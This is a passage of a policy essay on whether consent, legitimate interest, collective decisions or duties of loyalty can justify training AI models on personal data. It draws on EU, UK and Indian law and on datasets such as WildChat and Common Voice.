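A defender of Meta might say that search engines broke the norms of the early web in the same way, and that hardly anyone would now ban them. This is why Nissenbaum's second question is needed. A search engine led readers to the page, which is roughly what someone asking for help in public wants. A model trained on the post might answer other women's questions about miscarriage more kindly, which is a real benefit. But the training does nothing for the page or the people on it, and the model could probably learn the same thing from writers who offered their writing for training.

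The theory works less well where norms are still forming. Nobody can say with confidence what a typical person expects to happen to a post written in 2026, after three years of news about AI training. If people learn to expect training on their posts only because companies kept doing it, their expectation is poor evidence that the practice is fair. In the noyb survey, 27% of Meta's German users had not heard of the plan from anyone, which suggests that the expectation had not yet formed there in 2025.

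### Objecting instead of consenting

When the balancing test favors the developer, people can still object, but Article 21 gives them a weaker right than most objection forms imply. They must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the developer may continue if it shows compelling reasons that override those grounds. Only an objection to direct marketing is unconditional. People can require the developer to stop using their data while it considers the objection, and to erase the data if the objection succeeds.

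| | Consent | Objection under Article 21 | Meta's form in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | No training | Training goes ahead | Training goes ahead |
| Reasons the person must give | None | Grounds from their own situation | None |
| Whether the developer can refuse | No | Yes, for compelling reasons | No, by its own promise |

Meta's form is therefore more generous than the law requires, and the Cologne judges gave Meta credit for it, but Meta can go back to the legal minimum. The first row of the table matters more than the other two because people can withhold consent without doing or proving anything, while people who object have to know about the training, find the form and act in time.

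Meta tells users that even after a successful objection, it may still train on information about them, for instance if they appear in a photograph that someone else shared publicly. If a man publicly shares a wedding photograph that includes his sister, Meta could still train on it after she objects from her own account.

The right to object is harder to use when data has been scraped. The GDPR normally requires an organisation to inform people when it obtains their data from somewhere else, but it makes an exception where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Developers that scrape the web can often use the exception because they cannot find the people whose data they collected. People who are not told would not know to object. They would have to guess which companies scraped their data and write to each one, giving it enough information to identify them. The European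 Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 suggests that developers keep lists of people who do not want their data collected. Such lists would help, but they would also be new files of personal data about people who particularly value their privacy.

The effect of an objection also depends on whether the trained model itself contains personal data. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Researchers have extracted email addresses and phone numbers from language models, so a developer cannot simply assert that its model meets this standard. If a developer unlawfully trained a model that is not anonymous, regulators can order corrections, up to deletion of the model. The GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model, even if the training broke the law. This gives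 developers a useful incentive to prevent memorisation, but a developer could also break the rules in training and keep the product.

### What scrapers should leave out

On 7 July 2026, the EDPB adopted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) as a draft for public consultation. The guidelines apply to private organisations that scrape other people's websites, or reuse a dataset someone else scraped, to train generative AI. They do not cover data that a company already holds, so they do not apply to Meta's use of Facebook posts.

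In the draft, the Board repeats the three-step test and lists measures that could tip the balance in the developer's favour. Some apply before collection, such as deciding precisely what to collect, skipping certain sites, and checking whether synthetic data would work instead. Others clean the scraped data. The table applies the main measures to Ana's page, assuming it also lists her school email address.

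| Safeguard | What the developer does with Ana's page | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Source exclusion | Skips it if the school's site clearly opposes scraping, or is a kind of site that typically holds sensitive data | Copies of the page on other sites |
| Syntax-based filtering | Deletes anything shaped like an email address or phone number | "Ana Petrov teaches chemistry in Leeds" |
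| Pseudonymisation | Replaces her name with a code | Details that identify her in combination, such as her subject, school and town |
| Synthetic data | Trains on an invented teacher in place of the real one | Facts about real people, if the model that wrote the invented text had memorised them |

The approach in the last row has the most promise, because a model can learn how biographies of teachers read without learning about any actual teacher. Pseudonymisation suits ordinary people better than public figures, since a model trained on text that calls the prime minister "Person 412" would be of little use for answering questions about politics. A developer would need a way to tell the two groups apart, and the EDPB leaves much of that to case-by-case judgement.

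The Board also wants developers to scrape reliable sources, record the date, and later limit memorisation. The date matters for the people described as well as for accuracy. Ana may have left Leeds in 2021, but a model trained on an undated page that says she "teaches" there will still place her there.

The hardest problem is special category data. A crawler that collects a billion pages will pick up information about people's health, religion and politics, and legitimate interest alone cannot justify using it. Jameson observes in *Mind the gap*, a comparison of British and European rules, that none of the GDPR's exceptions fits model training neatly. The Board says the GDPR's ban on processing such data may not apply to incidental, leftover data if four conditions hold: the processing resembles what a search engine does, the developer did not mean to collect the data, it was hard to tell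 beforehand whether such data would turn up, and the developer takes steps to stop it spreading.

The first condition is the doubtful one. The CJEU was lenient with search engines partly because they can remove results on request. Google, for example, can stop showing an old article about a man's conviction in searches for his name without changing its other results. A developer can imitate this with an output filter, but the model keeps whatever it learned. Experiments on machine unlearning suggest that developers cannot yet remove a person from a model as cleanly, which weakens the comparison with search engines.

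### Supervision in London and Dublin

Developers apply the legitimate interest test to themselves, so somebody else needs to check the result. The UK kept the GDPR's three-step test after leaving the EU, and in 2025 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set up a programme to supervise the makers of large general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO chose eleven companies based on the risk that they were breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of riskier training data. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of them had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused this work with the eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, to open a formal investigation into the Grok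 chatbot, and that investigation is still running.

The changes include clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights, and tougher checks on the companies' safeguards. The ICO is monitoring whether the companies deliver them. These are worthwhile improvements, and getting DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to agree to any of them is an achievement. But as Stan describes them, they would leave a user who does nothing in the same position as before.

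The ICO also admitted that current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law, a finding that deserves more attention than the commitments. It is taking the problem to the government because it thinks industry, regulators and ministers must solve it together. A regulator might be expected to tell developers to change those practices instead. The ICO's more cautious response may be realistic, since no regulator wants to shut down ten of the world's biggest AI developers. But the finding also means the programme was supervising companies towards a standard that, by the ICO's own account, their methods make hard to meet.

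The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, matters more for the EU because it leads the supervision of the many large technology companies with European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), on its AI work from 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process separate from its formal inquiries. Companies bring their plans to the regulator before launch, and it recommends changes. The regulator expects a company relying on legitimate interest to have a written assessment of what the interest is, whether the processing is necessary for it, and whether people's interests and rights outweigh it.

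Early review suits AI training unusually well, because advice given before training can keep data out of a model. The drawback is that the public often learns the outcome from the company and rarely gets to read the assessment that persuaded the regulator.

This kind of supervision can change companies' plans. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (Data Protection Commission, 4 December 2026) reports that several companies had planned to train models on data that their AI agents extracted from users' private messages. All of them committed not to after what the DPC calls extensive engagement. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users alike and says it does not comply with the GDPR. It also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on special category data, and talks on that point continue.

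This protects people whom no consent pop-up could reach, such as friends who write to someone using an agent. But the DPC names none of the companies, supervises only those for which it is the lead authority, and obtained commitments rather than a binding decision that others must follow. For training in general, it still advises the public to look up each company's policy and opt out.

### The fight over Article 88bis

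EU lawmakers may soon write AI training into the GDPR. The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal included a new Article 88c, which would have confirmed that developers can use personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the clause as long as it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). In April, the member states rejected it altogether, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

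It reopened within six months. Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July, and a text leaked in September brought the clause back as Article 88bis. The member states agreed on it on 21 October. In the fullest account of the contents, Cornelißen describes these rules:

- Developers may rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system or model, and need no consent.
- The balancing of interests stays, because it is part of legitimate interest.
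- Safeguards and the right to object apply to all use of personal data for AI, whatever legal ground the developer relies on.
- Sensitive data may be present only incidentally, as a remnant. A developer that finds some must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

The Council's supporters say that this mostly confirms what developers already do and removes doubt about its legality. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who announced the agreement, promised lower compliance costs and more innovation, as quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The argument for legal certainty has some force, since the best-known European ruling on the question so far comes from a German court in urgent proceedings. In June, supporters of reform complained in a Truth on the Market blog post, *EU Digital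 Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), that the Council had moved much of the reform into non-binding explanations and EDPB guidance, leaving the real decisions to regulators.

Critics have been more vocal. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quotes noyb's founder, Max Schrems, warning that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. noyb's *AI*, issued two days after the agreement, calls this "digital expropriation". It argues that the article would cover people who were never an AI company's customers, and words they typed decades ago, and points out that the Council's safeguards refer to rights and duties that already apply. Teachers' unions object on behalf of students and educators, who have little choice about the software they use. ETUCE's *Students are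 not for Data Mining* (2026) asks governments to reject a text that would let companies train on their data.

Some of this criticism goes too far. noyb writes that the use of personal data for AI would become automatically lawful, but if Cornelißen's account is right, a developer would still have to pass the balancing test. Liberties' *Tech & Rights* contends that legitimate interest was made for low-risk situations, but nothing in the GDPR confines it to them. The safeguards also have some substance, because the right to object currently covers only some legal grounds, and the Council would extend it to every use of personal data for AI.

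noyb's main worry is still sound. A judge weighing Meta's interest against a user's would read an article in which the legislature names AI development as something legitimate interest can support, and might take the hint. The Council also dropped something valuable. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 included an unconditional right to object, and the Council's text falls back on Article 21, under which people must give reasons and the developer can refuse. A form like Meta's would remain a courtesy.

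A less noticed part of the package, a new Article 25a, may matter as much. According to Cornelißen, data with the names replaced by codes would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot tell whom it concerns. If a company replaced the names in a million customer emails with numbers and sold the emails to a developer who could not identify the customers, the GDPR would not apply to the developer's copy. The developer would need no legitimate interest, and the customers would have no right under the GDPR to object. If the developer passed the data to somebody who could identify them, the law would apply again. Much therefore depends on how strictly regulators judge whether a recipient can identify people, especially a recipient with a powerful language model.

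### How Germany voted

Reports conflict on whether Germany, the Council's biggest member, supported its agreement. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany voted against the Council's position together with Austria and Estonia. noyb says that the text passed with Germany's support. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), an investigation by the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, also reports that the German government helped restore the contested proposals.

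noyb's phrase and netzpolitik.org's report are probably both right, because the first describes Germany's stance on AI training and the second its vote on the package. Germany had pushed for looser rules throughout. Its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, promised in 2025 to give AI the training data it needs, and *Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Germany wanted a narrower definition of personal data. Germany objected to other parts of the final package, so it could support the AI training clause and still vote against the whole. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reported in June that it wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, and it also disliked the cookie rules.

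Estonia probably opposed the AI clause for a different reason. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) lists it with Bulgaria and Latvia among the states that objected because the GDPR is supposed to treat all technologies alike. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark wanted further changes to the rules.

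The European Parliament is just as divided. The two members leading its work on the package disagree about its purpose. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, does not believe Europe will become more competitive by hollowing out fundamental rights. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative and former Meta lobbyist, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. In October, they had more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Parliament must settle its position, due in February, before negotiations with the Council can begin, so the present rules will govern training for some time.

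### Whether balancing can replace consent

Consent protects people from harmful uses of their data and lets them decide for themselves. Balancing can also protect them, sometimes better than consent does. The DPC's refusal protects people who write to a friend's mailbox better than a perfect consent screen on every agent would. But balancing does not let people decide. When a court finds that Meta's interest outweighs that of the woman in Lyon, Meta has a justification for using her data without her agreement.

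That need not make the training wrong. Newspapers report on people against their wishes, and a free press depends on it. The public accepts that the reasons for such reporting are good enough without the person's agreement. For AI training to be justified in the same way, people who disagree with the outcome need grounds to trust the process behind it. At a minimum, someone other than the beneficiary should weigh the competing interests or thoroughly check how they were weighed, the decision should sometimes be against training, and the people affected should be able to see the reasoning and challenge it.

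Current practice partly meets these conditions. The developer does the first weighing of interests, although it has a stake in the result. The Irish regulator checks some plans before launch and has intervened at least twice, when it had Meta postpone its plan in 2024 and when it ruled out the use of private messages in 2026. Challenges are possible but slow, and the only court to weigh Meta's plan in time gave it a summary review. Transparency is the weakest point because developers rarely publish their assessments, so the woman in Lyon can't find out how Meta weighed her interests.

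Publishing legitimate interest assessments would cost little, and it would let journalists, academics and rival companies spot bad arguments before a regulator has to. If developers also submitted to an outside check before training, honored an unconditional right to object, and made a real effort to remove identities, legitimate interest could justify a good deal of training on public material. Without these safeguards, legitimate interest rests on the developer's own opinion that its plans are fair.

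The case is strongest for data like Ana's page, where the developer cannot ask and the alternative is to leave the page out. It is much weaker for chats and platform posts, because the company could ask its users directly, which is plainly less intrusive than using their data without asking. If a developer doesn't ask because too many people might refuse, that shows consent is inconvenient but not that training without it is necessary. Regulators have so far focused mostly on improving the objection forms for these users, but the more pressing question is why companies rely on objection forms instead of asking for consent.

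## Smaller opt-in datasets, collective decisions and duties on developers

Some researchers have asked people for conversations to use in AI training. In April 2023, a team from Cornell University, the Allen Institute for AI (a nonprofit) and two other universities put two chatbots online, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them free and without an account if they let the team publish their conversations. In just under 13 months the team collected WildChat, a public dataset of 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

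The five conditions of meaningful consent apply directly to a smaller opt-in dataset. They don't fit cases where a group decides for its members, or where the law puts duties on developers regardless of what people click, because nobody asks each person. A fair substitute in those cases is the standard suggested for legitimate interest: someone other than the developer weighs the interests, the decision sometimes goes against training, and the people affected can see the reasons and challenge them.

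### What volunteers agreed to

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step consent process. The first screen explained what data the team would collect, that it might publish or share them, and that it would keep them as long as necessary. A pop-up then asked visitors to confirm that "my data may be published or shared". Only people who agreed to both could use the chatbot.

So visitors actively agreed twice. The pop-up also highlighted the fact they were most likely to miss, so they were probably better informed than most people who accept a privacy policy. But their consent was much weaker on specificity. Zhao and colleagues list the purposes as research, improving the service and developing products, which rule out very little and don't mention AI training by name.

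It is less clear whether visitors agreed freely. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots for fiction, suggests that some may have had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT was banned. About a quarter of the addresses were in Russia and China. Someone with no other way to use GPT-4 has a strong reason to press "OK". But an attractive offer doesn't make consent unfree. A visitor who refused lost nothing she already had, whereas a Facebook user who leaves over AI training loses her groups and contacts.

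WildChat does not give contributors a workable way to withdraw their data. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a later version with 4.8 million conversations carries an open licence, so anyone can download and reuse it. Users had no accounts, and researchers can link their conversations only roughly, through scrambled internet addresses. This anonymity protects contributors, but it also makes withdrawal harder because a user who regrets a conversation would struggle to prove that it was hers.

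The nonprofit Mozilla started Common Voice in 2017 to collect recorded speech. Volunteers read sentences from a screen, other volunteers check the recordings, and Mozilla releases them for anyone to use. By early 2024, volunteers had recorded about 31,000 hours in 124 languages. They knew what the recordings were for, because the project exists to build a public speech dataset. And because Mozilla supplies the sentences, the recordings contain no stories about the volunteers' friends or relatives. WildChat's users could type anything about anyone, so Zhao and colleagues had to use software to remove names and phone numbers afterwards.

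People who download the Common Voice dataset must promise not to identify the speakers, but they can otherwise use the recordings as they like. A woman who reads sentences to help computers understand Welsh therefore can't stop a company from using her recordings to build a voice generator.

People who volunteer their data also differ from those who don't. Zhao and colleagues think most WildChat users worked in or around IT, because the chatbots were hosted on a website for AI developers and links to them circulated on Reddit. Anonymity probably attracted some of the others, and automated filters flagged 10.46% of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. In the English part of Common Voice, men contributed far more recordings than women did. A model trained on such data may work worse for people who didn't take part, and they may not realise that staying away has this effect.

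### What their data can train

Zhao and colleagues used the first three months of volunteers' conversations to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, as a chatbot. On a test in which GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, the resulting model scored 6.35, compared with 6.26 for Meta's own chat version and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. The difference between the two Llama models is too small to matter, so training on volunteers' chats worked about as well as Meta's own methods.

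Developers may not need that many volunteers for this stage. Zhao and colleagues question the need for such a large dataset, citing research in which a small, carefully chosen set of examples was enough. A large company could also afford the cost, but a university team had to suspend the GPT-4 chatbot for several months when money ran short.

Opt-in data is much harder to collect at the scale of pre-training. Llama 2 was pre-trained on an enormous body of text that nobody volunteered for the purpose, and the OpenAI models that wrote the replies in WildChat were trained on similar text. WildChat contains about 1.9 billion tokens, more than half of them written by the chatbots. Dolma, the public text collection, has three trillion, roughly 1,500 times as many. At WildChat's rate per contributor, matching Dolma would take more than 300 million volunteers.

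Speech has the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, its speech recogniser, on about 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, roughly 22 times as much as Common Voice had gathered in seven years.

One way around the shortage is to pre-train on text whose authors have licensed it for reuse or whose copyright has expired. In 2025 researchers released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text, and trained models on it that performed about as well as Llama 2 7B. But an author who licenses a text does not consent on behalf of the people it mentions. If Ana Petrov's school published its website under an open licence, the sentence about her teaching in Leeds could go into the collection without anyone asking her.

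### Asking about uses as well as training

A volunteer gives one answer to a very large question, since a model trained on her data can do almost anything. Hutiri and colleagues, researchers at Sony's AI division, want to break the question up. Their proposal, nuanced opt-in, concerns musicians, illustrators and others whose work, voice or likeness a model might imitate. They accept that agreeing to training remains a yes-or-no choice, because someone who agrees has no direct control over what the model does afterwards. So they add a second check each time a user asks the model for something:

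1. An AI agent reads the request and picks out any particular people or works that it names.
2. A second agent looks them up in a registry, where people record which uses they allow.
3. If the request meets every condition, the model produces the output and the system logs it so that the people concerned can be paid.
4. If not, the agent tells the user and suggests a request that would pass.

Anyone who isn't in the registry counts as having refused. Hutiri and colleagues give the example of a user who wants "Rolling in the Deep" sung in the voice of the musician Grimes, who lets people use her voice in original songs. The system refuses the request because her permission doesn't cover other people's songs and nobody has entered "Rolling in the Deep" in the registry.

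The registry is a good answer to Pistilli and Trevelin's worry about the voice actor who cannot foresee what a model will make her say. She could allow audiobooks, exclude political advertisements, and set an end date. If she changed her mind, the registry would stop new imitations at once, whereas removing her voice from the model might require a full retraining. The registry therefore meets the conditions that consent be specific and withdrawable much better than a single tick-box for training does.

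The proposal works only when a user names somebody in a request. Hutiri and colleagues concede that nobody can give consent for a whole genre, so a request for "a sad 1990s ballad" would be allowed. The proposal also wouldn't protect the woman in Lyon who asked about miscarriage support, because her post may shape how a model comforts strangers who will never type her name. A general chatbot couldn't treat everyone outside the registry as having refused, because it then couldn't discuss most politicians. Someone would also have to run the registry and settle conflicts between, say, a singer and a songwriter. Sony, which owns one of the world's largest music catalogues, would gain from any system that pays rights holders for each use.

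### India's consent law

India is preparing to regulate personal data without a general legitimate-interest ground. Under *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023), an organisation needs either consent or a listed "legitimate use". Despite the similar name, legitimate uses are specific situations such as medical emergencies, court orders and employment, and the Act gives companies no balancing test to apply to their own plans.

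The Act requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given through a clear affirmative action. People must be able to withdraw it about as easily as they gave it. They can read the request in English or any of 22 Indian languages, and the company has to prove that it gave notice and obtained consent. A training setting that is on by default would not satisfy these rules.

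Developers may still find ways around them. The Act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, and its own example is a woman who blogs her views. A developer could therefore train on an Indian blogger's posts without asking her, and she would have no right to object under the Act, although she would have one under the GDPR.

The Act normally does apply to data published by someone other than the person it describes. If the wedding photograph came from Jaipur, the Act would protect the sister, who posted nothing, but not the brother who posted his own face. A scraper can't tell which of them uploaded the picture, so it would have to leave out such photographs or risk breaking the law.

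A second gap could affect chats. Companies may use data that someone has voluntarily provided for a stated purpose, unless she indicates that she doesn't consent. The Act's examples are a pharmacy sending a receipt that a customer asked for and an estate agent looking for a flat on a client's behalf. A chatbot developer might argue that its users volunteer their chats for "improving our models" because the notice mentions that purpose. The examples suggest that lawmakers meant services that the person requested, so a court should reject the argument, but none has considered it yet.

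The Act also exempts processing for research if nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person and the researchers follow government standards. It is unclear whether this exemption covers commercial AI training. For five years after the law takes effect, the government can also exempt any company or class of companies from any part of it.

The consent rules and their penalties do not take effect until 13 May 2027. So far, the only new step is that companies can apply to become consent managers, licensed services that let people give and withdraw permission across many apps. Rijo (2026) reports in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* that registration opened on 13 November 2026 to Indian companies with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees. The Data Protection Board, which will judge the applications, had no announced members at the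 time.

India's DPDP Act could still change. An association of 21 news outlets challenged it in the Supreme Court in October 2026, and Kumar (2026) reports in *DPDP Act does not curtail freedom of press* that the government is open to amending it.

The same ministry is also developing a way to access training data that doesn't centre on consent. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) describes a draft framework for training models on records held by hospitals, banks and public agencies. Developers would sign electronic contracts, work with de-identified data in secure computing environments, and train with differential privacy. Consent isn't one of the framework's four technical pillars, though the ministry has a separate scheme for sharing an individual's records with their consent.

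This is sensible, since a hospital can't easily contact everyone it has treated in twenty years. But it suggests that even a government that writes consent into its main privacy law doesn't expect to get the data it wants for AI through consent.

### Letting an assembly decide

If it isn't possible to ask everyone, a representative group might decide for them. Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies, modelled on the citizens' assemblies that some governments use for difficult policy questions. An assembly would work like a jury that spends days or weeks on a single use of data.

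Their main example involves a start-up that wants to buy pictures from several online platforms to train an image generator. The users ticked a box years ago allowing the platforms to share data with third parties, but they couldn't have known about image generators. Many of the pictures also show people who never had an account. The platforms doubt that the old consent is enough, so they ask the national data protection authority for a decision. Kyi and colleagues imagine it proceeding as follows:

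- **Selection.** The authority surveys several thousand people, then randomly picks members from those who have uploaded pictures to the platforms and those who haven't. A separate assembly of women and racialised people meets as well, because AI systems have harmed these groups in the past.
- **Evidence.** The start-up and the platforms explain their plans. Independent lawyers and engineers give their own accounts, and members question everyone. Those who know little about AI get extra sessions.
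- **Decision.** Members can accept the use, accept it with conditions or reject it. In the example they reject it, because people who uploaded pictures before image generators existed had not agreed to this.
- **Review.** If the platforms later want to sell pictures uploaded since people learned about such generators, a new assembly with new members considers the question.

No such assembly has met. Kyi and colleagues invented the case and its outcome, and asked one outside expert to check that the procedure was realistic. The example shows how an assembly could refuse, but it isn't evidence that a real one would.

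Citizens' assemblies on other subjects provide better evidence. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three-quarters of assemblies' proposals had the support of more than 90% of members, and research suggesting that members are hard to manipulate. Irish voters legalised abortion in 2018 after an assembly recommended it. But governments don't have to follow assemblies' recommendations, and the French government dropped or weakened many of the proposals from its 2019–20 climate assembly.

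An assembly informs people better than the other methods here, because its members spend days on a question that most users would consider for a few seconds. It also costs little per person. The French assembly cost more than €5 million, which would be about two cents for each of Meta's 274 million EU users. Kyi and colleagues propose holding assemblies on purposes for using data rather than on individual companies, so that one decision could cover many developers.

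Under their suggested voting rule, only recommendations that at least 75% of members support would go forward. Suppose that an assembly of 100 people started with the views that Gallup found among Meta's German users, with 66 opposed to training, 27 indifferent and seven in favour. Neither permission nor refusal would reach 75 votes unless some members changed their views, so the outcome could depend on what happens without a recommendation. An assembly would therefore still need a default, and someone would have to settle beforehand that no decision means no training.

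### Trusts and other intermediaries

A standing body, such as a data trust, could represent people for longer than an assembly does. Members of a trust hand control of their data, or of rights such as the right to object, to trustees who must act in their interest. The trustees could then negotiate with developers, as the actors' union does for voice actors.

Data trusts have been piloted but have attracted few members. In 2019 the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, completed three government-funded trials, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and a London borough's data. The trials mostly involved organisations sharing data with each other, and none appears to have become a lasting trust for the public. Since 2023 the EU has offered an official label for organisations that collect donated data for the public good, but very few have taken it up.

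Intermediaries have grown faster where they get people something they want. In India, licensed "account aggregators" pass a customer's bank records to a lender with her consent, for example to support a loan application. They have handled well over 100 million consents since 2021. The new consent managers extend this model. The law makes them accountable to the individual, whereas European cookie-banner suppliers work for the websites. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that the government aims to give citizens greater control over consent. But consent managers pass on people's choices and don't bargain for them. Users would still have to decide about each company, unless the managers offered a way to refuse all AI training at once.

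The most encouraging example is a small dataset of Māori speech. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, asked its community to record phrases in the language, and about 2,500 people supplied some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Common Voice, by comparison, had averaged about 250 hours per language after seven years. Te Hiku trained a speech recogniser on the recordings and kept control of them, allowing only uses that benefit Māori people. Contributors couldn't know every future project, but they knew who would decide and on what principle, much as donors to a well-run biobank do.

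This probably explains the response better than any feature of the website does. It may also make the model hard to copy, because ChatGPT's users share no language, institutions or purpose that a trustee could defend for them.

### What a group may do to someone who disagrees

An assembly might approve training on public posts even though some people object. Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that collective consent reduces individual autonomy, and they would let people opt out of an assembly's decisions. They also describe a more modest version in which the assembly recommends a default that each person can accept or change. This version fits the GDPR better because the law treats consent as an individual decision.

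Approval by an assembly of 100 strangers who meet for a few weekends can be a good reason for a law or a default, but it doesn't mean that people who object have consented to the use of their data, because one person can't consent for another. A defender of stronger collective power could reply that elected parliaments also bind dissenters, for instance through taxes. But voters can remove a parliament and courts can strike down laws that violate rights, while the assembly is subject to neither check.

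A group needs less justification to refuse a use than to approve one on its members' behalf. If an assembly rejects a use and one user would have liked to take part, the developer can invite her to volunteer, and little is lost if it doesn't. Research with Indigenous communities often follows a similar rule. Researchers need approval from both the community and each participant, so the community can turn a study away but can't enrol a member who doesn't want to join.

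Opting out of a collective decision doesn't help people the developer can't identify. If the assembly in Kyi and colleagues' example had said yes, the start-up could have honoured an objection from the man who uploaded the wedding photograph. But to honour an objection from his sister, it would have had to search millions of pictures for her face, a worse intrusion than the one she objected to.

An assembly can't provide consent for people like her, but it could improve the balancing test. Its members would be independent of the developer, hear evidence against the plan and be able to publish their reasons. That would meet most of the substitute standard if the regulator took the assembly's refusal seriously.

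### A duty of loyalty

Richards and Hartzog would rely on consent only for rare and serious choices, and have proposed a duty of loyalty for the rest. Under this duty, an organisation that people trust with their data must not use the data, or design its products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. They borrow the idea from the law on trustees, lawyers and others with power over people who depend on them. A developer couldn't defend a disloyal use of someone's chats by pointing to a click on "Agree", just as a lawyer can't excuse betraying a client by pointing to a clause in the contract.

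The table applies the duty to practices that chatbot developers have followed or considered, or could adopt. The verdicts are estimates because no court has applied such a duty to AI training.

| Practice | Likely verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training on private messages that an AI agent finds in a user's mailbox | Forbidden | It exposes the user and her correspondents, and she only wanted help with her email |
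| Using chats about debt to train a model that sells expensive loans | Forbidden | It turns what users disclosed against them |
| Training on a whole conversation because an opted-out user rated one reply | Probably forbidden | The company already knows that she refused |
| Training on recipe questions after removing identifying details | Allowed | Users get better answers at almost no risk |
| Training on all chats by default, including those about health | Disputed | Most users may benefit slightly, while a few could suffer serious harm |

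The first verdict matches the commitments that the Irish regulator obtained on private messages without any explicit duty of loyalty. The last verdict shows why critics think regulators would struggle. Users' interests differ, so a billion people have no single "best interest" for an official to find. One patient with a rare disease might want every model to learn from patients like her, while another might fear that her employer will find out about her illness.

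Richards and Hartzog respond by combining the general duty with narrower rules for particular activities, such as collecting data or personalising a service. Judges have worked out the duties of trustees case by case for centuries, and American regulators already enforce an equally open-ended ban on "unfair" business practices. This is a fair reply, but case law develops slowly, and developers often replace their models.

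The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a US House committee approved by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but which never became law, had a part entitled "Duty of Loyalty", much of which consisted of specific limits, such as allowing a company to collect only the data it needs for a product. Specific limits are easier to enforce than a general duty and make it easier for developers to predict what is prohibited, but they will miss new practices that a general duty would cover.

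In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper objection to a related proposal, which would treat online platforms as "information fiduciaries". They argued that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, which would conflict with a duty to users whenever users' data was profitable. This conflict is real, but it also exists in other industries. A drug company's directors serve its shareholders too, yet they may not sell a medicine that the regulator has banned. Somebody outside the company therefore has to enforce the duty to users, because the directors' own incentives won't ensure that they follow it.

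Consent is also meant to let people refuse for their own reasons, which a duty of loyalty doesn't protect. A user may want to keep her chats out of training because she dislikes the company or doesn't want to help build military systems, even if the training could never harm her. A perfectly loyal developer could still decide that training serves her interests and go ahead, so a duty of loyalty needs to be paired with a right to refuse.

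### How the alternatives compare

| | Opt-in from fewer people | Collective decision | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data it can cover | Volunteers who use a service or join a project | Everyone in the group, including data collected years ago | Everyone the law names |
| Main cost | Less data, and payment or free services for volunteers | Millions of euros per major decision, and months of delay | Inspections, lawsuits and abandoned products |
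| Evidence | Working datasets and models trained on them | Real assemblies on other subjects, and a few small intermediaries | Long use in other professions, and a few regulatory commitments |
| People who aren't users | Protected only if the developer keeps them out of the data | Can sit on the assembly, but often can't opt out | Protected only if the duty extends beyond customers |

Szikszai thinks consent can still be meaningful and feasible when a company trains on its own users' data, though the dataset would be smaller and the model might be less accurate. WildChat supports this for the later stages of training, where volunteers' chats were good enough. It provides no evidence that developers can drop scraped text from pre-training. The Common Pile comes closest to providing that evidence, but the people described in it weren't asked for consent.

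Opt-in datasets have a solid record but do nothing for people developers never ask. Collective decisions could include those people, but they have hardly been tried with data. Te Hiku, the closest thing to a working example, relied on its members' individual agreement as well as a collective rule.

Duties on developers can protect people like Ana Petrov, but a duty of loyalty as Richards and Hartzog describe it may not, because it protects people who have trusted an organisation with their data. Petrov has never dealt with the developer that scraped her school's website. A developer loyal to its own users might scrape more to give them a better chatbot, even if that harmed her. The duties that help her are those owed to anyone who appears in the data, such as removing email addresses before training, skipping sites that typically hold sensitive information and testing whether the model repeats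 personal details. The developer can carry these out without knowing who she is, and they protect her even if she never hears of them.
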